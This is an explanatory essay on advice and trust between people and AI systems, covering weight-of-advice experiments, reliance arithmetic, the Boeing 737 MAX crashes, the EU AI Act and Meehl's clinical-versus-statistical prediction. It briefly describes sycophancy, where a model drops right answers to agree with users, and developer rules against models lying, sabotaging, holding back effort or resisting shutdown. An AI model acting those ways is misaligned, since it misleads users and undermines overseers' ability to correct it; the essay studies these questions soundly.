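# Trust and advice between people and AI systems

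## Advice, trust and what a joint decision loses when one side stops listening

People increasingly make decisions with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually with one party advising the other. A diagnostic program proposes a diagnosis, which a doctor accepts or rejects. A forecasting model predicts next month's sales, and a manager adjusts the order. People also advise the systems. The doctor may tell the program that the shadow on the scan is an old scar, and a driver may tell her navigation system that roadworks block its chosen route. The system then keeps its answer or changes it. Whether the receiver is a person or a system, it can err by ignoring correct advice or by accepting incorrect advice.

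Throughout, advice means a recommendation or an estimate that the receiver may accept, weigh or reject. An instruction comes from someone with authority and settles what the receiver may or must do. A hospital that forbids its diagnostic program to order treatment has given an instruction, which holds however accurate the program is. The doctor's remark about the scar is advice, and its worth depends on whether she is right. An operator who presses a stop button both instructs the machine to stop and supplies evidence that something has gone wrong. Either party overrides the other by deciding against its recommendation or order, and defers by letting the other's judgement settle the matter.

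A second distinction is between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on another party whose performance one cannot fully check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the other party's advice. Each can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may have to use a system they do not much trust, and may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

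A survey of users' trust in an AI system is a weak guide to how often they will follow its advice, and a still weaker guide to whether they will follow it at the right moments. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about relying on the system had a correlation of only 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Trust may even make people worse at judging when to follow advice. *Trust is a two-way street* (2025) notes that people who trust an adviser tend to follow the advice without vigilant checking, which saves effort but makes them less likely to catch the adviser's mistakes.

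### The judge–advisor experiment

Psychologists had a standard way of studying advice long before the adviser was a machine. They call it the judge–advisor system and credit it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is simply the person who decides. She first makes an estimate on her own, say of the distance between two cities. She then sees the estimate of an adviser, who has worked independently, and finally gives a second estimate, which may or may not differ from her first. Because the experimenter has both of her answers, the shift between them shows how much the advice moved her. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

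weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge starts at 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 112, she has moved 12 of the 40 units between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 12/40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it is hard to interpret when a judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it. These cases seem to be rare.

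How far the judge moved is one question, and how far she ought to have moved is another, which *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* takes up. Statistics gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose that neither party errs systematically in one direction and that their errors are independent. The weight that makes the expected squared error smallest is then

best weight = V(judge) / (V(judge) + V(adviser)),

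where V is the variance of each party's errors, roughly the square of a typical error. Two equally accurate parties should meet in the middle, at 0.5, because their random errors partly cancel. If the adviser's typical error is half the judge's, the adviser's variance is a quarter of hers and the best weight rises to 0.8. A judge who gives that adviser only 0.3 still cuts her expected squared error by about half, but she could have cut it by four fifths.

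People tend to give advice too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that participants discounted advice relative to their own opinions, which they called egocentric discounting. This is the most consistent finding on how people use advice, according to *Seeking advice*. *Seeking advice* adds that people usually do best by averaging their own estimate with the adviser's, but that they combine the two in only some cases.

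*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) shows how much people discount advice and how much accuracy they lose by doing so. Yaniv asked 30 students to date 15 historical events. For each event, a computer then showed them an estimate picked at random from those of earlier participants, and they gave a final answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. In his sample question, a student first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then receives the advice 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so each date is nearly four decades off, but their average is off by less than two years. The students' mean weight of advice was only 0.27, meaning that on average they moved 27% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. A student who gave the Suez advice that weight would have answered about 1885, which is still about sixteen years off.

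The students and their advisers came from the same population and were about equally accurate, so the students had no good reason to favour their own estimates. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight for the advice was 0.44. The students' mean error still fell from 56.2 years to 44.8, and raising every weight by 0.17 to make up the shortfall would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from considering a second opinion at all. If that holds more widely, people lose little accuracy by mildly favouring their own view and much more by ignoring advice altogether.

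Yaniv and Kleinberger explain that people discount advice because they have access to their own reasons but little or none to the adviser's, so their own view looks better supported. Yaniv's data fit this account. The more knowledgeable half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. In a follow-up with 48 participants, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and only 0.17 to advice far from it. Discounting distant advice may be partly sensible, since a wildly different date from a fellow student is often a bad guess, but the same habit would also lead people to dismiss a well-informed adviser who has noticed something major that they missed.

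Giving advice more weight does not solve the problem when some of the advice is good and some is bad. In a third experiment, with 76 participants, Yaniv generated the advice by raising or lowering each first estimate by a fixed number of years, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Participants gave the helpful advice somewhat more weight. Among the more knowledgeable, for instance, advice at a middling distance from the first estimate received a weight of 0.33 when it was helpful and 0.23 when it was not. But they could not tell good advice from bad well enough to improve their estimates much, and their mean error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4.

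These were small experiments with trivia questions, but the broader literature has similar findings. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it was flattering. This information about the adviser was the only factor tested that had an independent effect on the overall weight people gave to advice. Bailey and colleagues warn that it can lead people to give too little weight to accurate advice that looks poor and too much to inaccurate advice that looks expert.

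Discounting advice may not deserve to be called a bias. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, concedes that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they also have to live outside the laboratory, where too much trust can have very bad results. On this account, discounting is a reasonable general policy that works badly when an experimenter has arranged for the advice to be honest. This is a plausible defence of the habit, but people still lose accuracy when they discount advice from an honest and competent adviser, and it would be better if they could recognise when they have one.

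Most of these experiments used human advisers, but the procedure does not require them, and Bailey and colleagues also count an algorithm's estimate as advice. People may treat the same estimate differently when they know that an algorithm produced it. Rejecting it for that reason is called algorithm aversion.

### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Many decisions people make with AI are choices between options, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a transaction is fraudulent. A person who disagrees with the advice can't settle on an answer in between, so she either keeps her own or switches. If exactly one of the two answers is right, she can keep a right answer, keep a wrong one, switch from wrong to right, or switch from right to wrong.

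| The person's first answer | The AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | keeps her answer | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | switches | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | switches | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | keeps her answer | under-reliance |

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use this scheme, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, in a study of people who classified diseases with an AI tool. (They call under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance".) Two shares sum the outcomes up. Relative AI reliance is the share of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which she stands firm. Reliance is fully appropriate when both equal 1: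 the person accepts advice whenever it is right and rejects it whenever it is wrong.

Both measures are necessary because either one is easy to maximise alone. A person who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. For the same reason, how often people agree with an AI doesn't measure whether they use it well.

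The table leaves out cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the machine or reached the same conclusion alone. To count the four outcomes, researchers must also record the person's answer before she sees the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. When a tool shows its answer together with the case, there is no record of the person's first answer, so the people who run the tool will find it hard to know which outcomes they are getting.

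### A person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80%

A small calculation shows how much is at stake in these outcomes. Suppose that a person and an AI answer yes/no questions. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, so that a question which defeats one of them is neither more nor less likely to defeat the other. Out of 100 questions one would expect the following:

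- both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, that is 56 questions;
- only the AI is right on 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, or 24 questions;
- only the person is right on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, or 14 questions;
- both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, or 6 questions.

They disagree on 24 + 14 = 38 questions, and since each question has only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. Where they agree, the shared answer stands. Everything therefore depends on how the person handles the 38 disagreements:

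right answers out of 100 = 56 + 24 × (relative AI reliance) + 14 × (relative self-reliance)

| At each disagreement the person ... | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| always knows who is right | 1 | 1 | 94 |

A person who ignores the AI scores 10 points lower than one who always follows it, and 24 points lower than one who always picks the right answer when they disagree. As the first three rows show, a person who follows the AI in a fixed share of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores between 70 and 80. Following it in a quarter of them gives her 72.5, and in three quarters, 77.5. She can't get past 80 this way, however often she follows it. To beat the AI, she has to pick the right answer in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements,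 or about 63%. To beat her own unaided score of 70, she has to be right in more than 14, or about 37%, which is fewer than she would get right on average by tossing a coin.

This is why researchers distinguish two standards of success. Augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better together than either would alone. In the example, any result above 70 is augmentation, but only a result above 80 is synergy. A team at 75 therefore achieves augmentation without synergy, which is also the average pattern in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with such teams. An AI tool reported to have "improved human performance" might have done even better alone. No team can score above 94 by choosing between the two answers, since both are wrong on the remaining 6 questions.

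The coin-tosser scores 75 where 94 was possible, a loss of 19 points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides such a loss into a part due to relying on the AI too much or too little and a part due to not telling the signals apart. She follows the AI in 19 of the 38 disagreements. Had she followed it equally often but chosen the occasions perfectly, all 19 switches would have been right, and so would 14 of the 19 answers she kept, for a total of 56 + 19 + 14 = 89. Five of her lost points thus come from following the AI too seldom, and fourteen from not knowing when to follow it. Persuading her to trust the AI more could recover the five points, raising her score to 80, but to recover the other fourteen she would have to get better at telling when the AI is right.

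The example also shows a flaw in an older way of measuring reliance. About half of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis count any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, and any right final answer as appropriate reliance, whatever the person thought first. If the person in the example answered every question without seeing the AI's advice, this method would still count her as over-relying on the AI in the 6 questions that both get wrong and as relying on it appropriately in the 70 that she gets right.

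Independent errors are a generous assumption, because a person and an AI who learned from the same textbooks may well fail on the same questions. In the extreme case, the AI is right on every question the person gets right, plus 10 more. They then disagree on only those 10 questions, and perfect discernment yields 80 correct answers, the same as always following the AI. If instead they never fail on the same question, they disagree on 50, and perfect discernment yields 100. An adviser that makes different mistakes from the person can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes. How much each party can add depends on which questions it gets wrong, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

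If errors are independent, disagreement is at least a useful warning. The two agree on 62 of the 100 questions, and their shared answer is right on 56 of those, or about 90%. When they disagree, the AI is right only 63% of the time. A team with an hour for checking should spend it on the disagreements, provided that somebody can find out more.

### When the machine is the one that does not listen

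The same arithmetic applies when the person advises the AI. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 80%, perhaps because she has examined the patient and the AI has only the laboratory results. An AI that keeps its own answer against every objection is right 70% of the time. One that gives way to every objection is right 80% of the time, and one that could tell sound objections from unsound ones would be right 94% of the time. The same four outcomes are possible, since the AI can keep or abandon a right answer when the objection is mistaken, and accept or reject a sound correction when its answer is wrong. A language model that drops a right answer to agree with its user is over-relying on a person, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

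So always yielding is no more a solution for the machine than for the person. In the 70/80 example with the person as the better party, a machine that always yields gives up 14 right answers for the person's wrong ones. If the machine has the better record, the pair does only as well as the person would alone.

The arithmetic, however, leaves some things out. Someone has to answer for the decision, which is hard for a person who may never override the machine. Some disagreements are about what the person wants, and the machine's record on factual questions does little to settle those. The party who is better on average may also be worse in the case at hand, without either of them being able to tell. People who accept every number above can therefore still disagree about who should yield, and they hold four main views.

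One view is that the person should make the final decision, because people bear the consequences, answer for the decision and must be able to stop a machine that goes wrong. Another is that the decision should go to whichever has the better record on that kind of decision, and that neither should override the other on a hunch. A third view, rooted in AI safety research, is that the machine should act on its own judgement when it is confident and defer to the person when it is unsure, especially about what the person wants. The last is that the person and the machine should exchange estimates, revise them in light of each other's and divide the cases according to who does better on which, with neither having the final say in every case.

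## The case for giving the person the last word

The view that a person should have the last word does not depend on people being better judges than AI systems. Someone who holds it can accept that an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, and still want the person to decide. On this view, the AI may argue for its advice as strongly as its evidence warrants, but the person can reject the advice and stop the AI, even if the AI has the better record.

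One reason to give the person the last word is that people can be held accountable. A patient can ask the doctor who approved an operation for her reasons, complain to her employer or sue her, and none of this works on a diagnostic program. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops this idea into two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and her own responsibility for it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that people who use opaque AI in medicine or war should at first think of themselves as handlers, like people who work with dogs. A handler can't predict everything her dog will do, but she knows its habits and is responsible for what happens when she sends it in. Wood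 expects such teams to grow into something more like collaboration, so his argument supports human responsibility more strongly than it supports a permanent human veto.

People also care about things that the machine's objective leaves out. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but ignores nearby civilians. A soldier who calls off the strike lowers the system's hit rate but may be doing what the law of war requires. The 80% in the example above has the same weakness, since it counts only the kind of success that somebody chose to score. Some decisions also belong to the person regardless of how well the machine performs. A patient may refuse a treatment that would probably lengthen her life, even if the program's prognosis is very accurate.

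The remaining argument is that in an emergency, someone with another source of information has to be able to stop the machine. A machine misled by faulty data will usually act with full confidence, because it would use the same data to check itself.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when people can't stop an automated system in time. The plane's flight-control software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was conventional software that wasn't trained on data, but it acted on its own and repeatedly worked against the pilots.

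MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A small vane on each side of the aircraft measured the angle at which the wing met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of the vanes. If the angle is too steep, the wing can stall, so when the reading was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the same stabiliser with switches on the control wheel.

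KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the first crash, describes the design's other weaknesses. Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 in the nose-down direction. Two uncorrected activations were therefore enough to reach the stop. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up, the software reset and could act again. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but not when MCAS was commanding it. The pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches, which disabled electric trim and left them to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.

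On 28 October 2018 engineers fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a left-hand sensor misaligned by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, a stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments on both sides of the cockpit and concluded that his own were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat warned them that the aircraft was diving. The crew used the cutout switches after about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time MCAS had activated 12 times. When the captain later switched electric trim back on, the nose dropped again, so he cut it out and they trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. His entry in the aircraft's log did not mention the runaway trim or how the crew had dealt with it.

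The next crew took off the following morning as flight 610. The captain kept the aircraft under control for a little over five minutes. MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, and the crew trimmed it back up each time. He then asked the first officer to take over without telling him about the constant trimming. The first officer, who had been searching a handbook for the right checklist, used shorter presses of the trim switch to counter the nose-down trim. Within a minute the stabiliser had gone from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to its nose-down limit. The force on the column passed 100 pounds (45 kilograms), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

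After this crash, pilots learned that MCAS existed. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with uncommanded trim, but did not order formal training. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one read about 15. MCAS first activated for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed up for two seconds, and MCAS activated again five seconds after he stopped. He trimmed up once more, the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed.

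The switches worked, and a third MCAS command did not move the stabiliser. But the stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, far below the 5.6 units set at takeoff, and the aircraft was accelerating past its maximum operating speed. The crew held the nose up for two and a half minutes with an average pull of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it wasn't working. The crew then appear to have switched electric trim back on, because the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up commands, which it could not have done with the switches off. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The recording ended 23 seconds after that activation began, and all 157 people on board died.

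Investigators disagree about how much the second crew could have done. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* relates that the Ethiopian report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, objected that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months earlier, and argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* adds that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust. Both positions are compatible with the record. The pilots had a way to override MCAS, but they used it only after the aircraft was badly out of trim, and then apparently undid it.

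The MCAS case gives fairly good support to the last-word view in one respect, because the pilots had information that MCAS lacked. A captain could look across the cockpit at a second set of instruments, whereas MCAS used one sensor and had no way to detect that it was wrong. This doesn't mean that pilots should overrule every automatic system, and aviation has settled on the opposite rule for collision-avoidance advisories. The formal power to switch MCAS off was also not enough, because the crew first had to identify an unfamiliar fault among several alarms.

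Boeing's redesign made it much easier for pilots to overrule MCAS. The software now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* traces most of the danger to the old reset rule. MCAS should have waited for the measured angle to fall below the threshold before acting again, but it reset whenever the pilot used the trim, so each correction allowed it to activate again. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also required airlines to train pilots on MCAS failures, including in flight simulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

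### What the law and the developers ask for

European law now contains a general version of this requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or judges whether someone qualifies for a loan. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. She must also be able to decide not to use the system, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The maker must enable her to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

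The Act doesn't oblige anyone to review every output, and it qualifies these abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". But when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

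The Act's high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other European safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 covers what a person can do to a system. Developers of language models have also published rules for how the system should behave when it disagrees. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) allows the model Claude to dispute what it hears, including from Anthropic, to raise objections through legitimate channels, and to refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong. Claude may not pursue the disagreement by lying, sabotaging the task, secretly holding back effort, or resisting shutdown or retraining.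 Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct the mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gives them. It asks models to push back politely when a request seems to run against the user's own interests and then to respect the user's decision, and it forbids them to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown.

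In the terms used here, the model's objection is advice, and a command to stop or to submit to correction is an instruction. Neither company gives people full command of its model. A person can make Claude stop, but Claude may decline to do other things she asks. Her last word is therefore firmest when she wants to halt something already under way, which is what the MAX pilots needed to do. Both documents state what the developers intend, which is weaker evidence than a record of how their models behave. The later formal analysis of obedience covers whether a machine that is sure of itself has any reason to comply.

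### Whom jurors blame

A person who has the last word will have to answer for her decision, and what she expects to answer for may influence what she decides. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as mock jurors. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI recommends either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought her no comparable protection.

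Missed diagnoses produce a larger and more worrying effect. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%.

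The participants read short descriptions on their own, without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, so the percentages are weak evidence about real verdicts. The direction of the effect matters more, because a radiologist who expects jurors to reason like this has a motive to report whatever the AI flags, even when she believes it is a false alarm. If she dismissed the flag and turned out to be wrong, it would look damning in court. She would still have the legal right to override the AI but would seldom use it.

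Lawmakers and employers might hope to correct this by making doctors pay for errors that they could have caught. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, works out when that would succeed, in a theoretical model with assumed figures. A doctor can either quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis or make her own. Quick confirmation is right 90% of the time, and independent diagnosis, which takes more effort, 95%. An error causes a loss L, of which the doctor bears a share θ and the online platform that employs her bears the rest. She chooses to diagnose independently when the liability she avoids is worth more than the extra effort:

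θ × L × (0.95 − 0.90) > extra effort

With a loss of 2,000 and an extra effort that Xiao values at 60, this becomes 100 × θ > 60, so the doctor makes her own diagnosis only if her share of the loss exceeds 0.60. If the loss is 4,000, a share above 0.30 is enough. But the platform sets the share, and a higher one adds legal and administrative costs and makes doctors harder to keep. In Xiao's main example, the platform's cheapest policy is a share of 0.40. Doctors then bear that share of the loss from errors that their working conditions encourage, and they still confirm whatever the AI proposes.

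### A person who can only say yes

Xiao's doctors illustrate the main objection to this view. If the person nearly always approves what the machine recommends, her last word adds no control and mostly provides someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the problem after the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. She argues that a human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame despite having had little control over what happened. If so, a law that puts a person in charge may even make matters worse, since the makers of a bad system can point to that person's signature.

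The MAX gives the objection a good deal of support. KNKT found that Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within three seconds. It also noted that such assessments leave human error out of the probability calculation, even though they often count on the crew to contain a failure. Boeing thus relied on pilots to make a single-sensor design acceptable, but did not tell them the system existed. After the second crash, the investigation became an argument about whether the pilots had trimmed properly.

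Defenders of the last word reply that these people never really had it. To have it, a person needs enough time to form her own judgement, which depends partly on staffing. Xiao's platform employs five doctors for 50 patients an hour. At five minutes a patient, they can see 60 an hour. An independent diagnosis takes ten minutes, and at that rate they can see only 30, so the queue would grow by 20 patients every hour. Any one doctor may reject the AI's diagnosis in a particular case, but the platform would need at least nine doctors for all of them to diagnose independently as a routine.

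She also needs training for when the machine is wrong, which she may rarely encounter in ordinary work. The Ethiopian crew had received written instructions about uncommanded trim and did find the right switches. But they had not learned through practice, with the stall warning going and the column pulling against them, how much to trim before using the switches and why to leave them off afterwards. It is impossible to know whether practice would have saved them, but the FAA later required simulator sessions that address this gap.

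Finally, she needs the power to refuse. The machine must yield when she overrules it, which MCAS did only until its next activation, and her employer must accept her decision too. If a bank requires a loan officer to justify her decision in writing only when she departs from the software's recommendation, it makes agreeing easier, whatever its policy on human judgement. It could ask for reasons in both cases, or have her record her own assessment before she sees the recommendation. The second arrangement would also show how often she catches wrong advice. Article 26 goes some way towards this by requiring that overseers have authority as well as competence, but nobody will know how strictly regulators interpret "authority" until the duties apply.

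These replies are persuasive, but giving a person the last word takes resources that some organisations won't provide. Nobody can consider each decision when a content-moderation system makes thousands a minute. In such cases, defenders of human authority have to place it with the people who choose the system, set its limits and decide when to withdraw it, and hold them responsible instead of whoever was at the screen. The MAX redesign used some of both approaches. It let pilots overpower MCAS with the control column, and it required two sensors to agree, so the aircraft depended less on pilots managing to do so. The replies leave open whether people with enough time, training and authority improve on the machine's decisions when they overrule it, which only the record of overrides can show.

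## The case for following whichever party has the better record

A bank whose software predicts defaults better than its loan officers can still give the officers the final say, but it will probably make more bad loans. People who hold the second view think the extra losses are usually not worth accepting. For each kind of decision, they would let the party with the better record decide and forbid the other to overrule it on a hunch. The same rule would give the officers the final say if they predicted defaults better. Most of the evidence for this view, however, comes from contests that human experts lost or tied.

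### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts in her head, and in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. Meehl asked which method is right more often when both use the same facts and there are only a few possible outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) stresses these limits of the comparison, since Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

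The formulas in these contests were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each Illinois parolee one point for every favourable factor on a list of 21, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists who judged the parolees did no better overall and left many cases undecided.

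Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two more early studies. In one, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. An equation using only the aptitude score and school grades did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. In the other, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 85% of the 139 patients who did not improve, compared with 49% for the psychiatric staff. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, so clinicians supplied much of the information, but the scale combined it better than they did.

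By 1954 about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's, and the clinicians had not clearly done better in any of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues later searched for every such comparison published in English since the 1920s, and reported the full results in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). According to Grove and Meehl's summary, the search found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal in another 64, and clearly worse in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy.

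The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience made little difference. The 8 studies in which the clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, so Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. A later meta-analysis, Aegisdottir (2006), shows a similar pattern. By Recht's count, 52% of its 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method and 10% favoured the clinicians.

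In nearly half of the 136 studies, the formula and the clinician were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because a formula is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply one. The savings are a good reason to use the formula, but they do little to justify forbidding clinicians to depart from it, because where the two are equally accurate, overrides don't reduce accuracy on average.

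The psychologist Robyn Dawes helped to explain why such simple formulas do well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he argued that people are good at choosing which factors matter but bad at combining them. Even a formula that weights every factor equally therefore tends to beat their judgment, because it combines the factors the same way every time. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout propose a "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling", by which statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts with the same evidence. They also cite a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters did.

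Recht argues that scoring predictions by their average success almost guarantees this result. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical records and that 70 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule that predicts "no new offence" for everyone is right 70 times. A parole board with the same data cannot tell which 30 will reoffend, and if it names 30 at random it will be right about 58 times (49 of the 70 and 9 of the 30). Under this scoring, the best prediction for each group depends only on how often each outcome occurs in it, which a statistical rule estimates. To beat the rule, the board needs information that the rule lacks, or a reason to think that the frequencies have changed.

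### Broken legs

Experts often propose a compromise in which the rule makes the prediction and the expert amends it when she disagrees. On a yes/no question, an override corrects an error if the rule was wrong and introduces one if it was right, so overriding improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. The person in the earlier example was right 70% of the time overall, against the AI's 80%, but she was right in only 14 of their 38 disagreements. If she overrode the AI every time they disagreed, the pair would have a net loss of about one right answer for every four overrides.

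Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the forecast to nearly zero, however good the table's record is. The example is persuasive because anyone can check that the leg is broken, and a broken leg almost certainly keeps a man at home. A parole officer may feel that a prisoner has reformed, which the table also leaves out, but nobody can check whether he has or knows how often such feelings are right.

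Real broken legs are also rare, so an expert who looks for them has to avoid false alarms. Suppose a rule is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and one case in 100 contains a broken leg that makes the rule wrong. An expert who spots it gains one right answer. But if she also overrides the rule in two ordinary cases, she loses 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 right answers on average, and would have done better never to override. With ten false alarms, she loses six and ends up five behind the rule.

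Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often clinicians are right when they override the statistical table. When a clinician says that a case is different, or that she is surer this time, one should check how often she was right when she said so before. If she did worse than the table on those occasions, Meehl would ignore her. By the same reasoning, a clinician whose overrides have usually been right should be allowed to make more of them.

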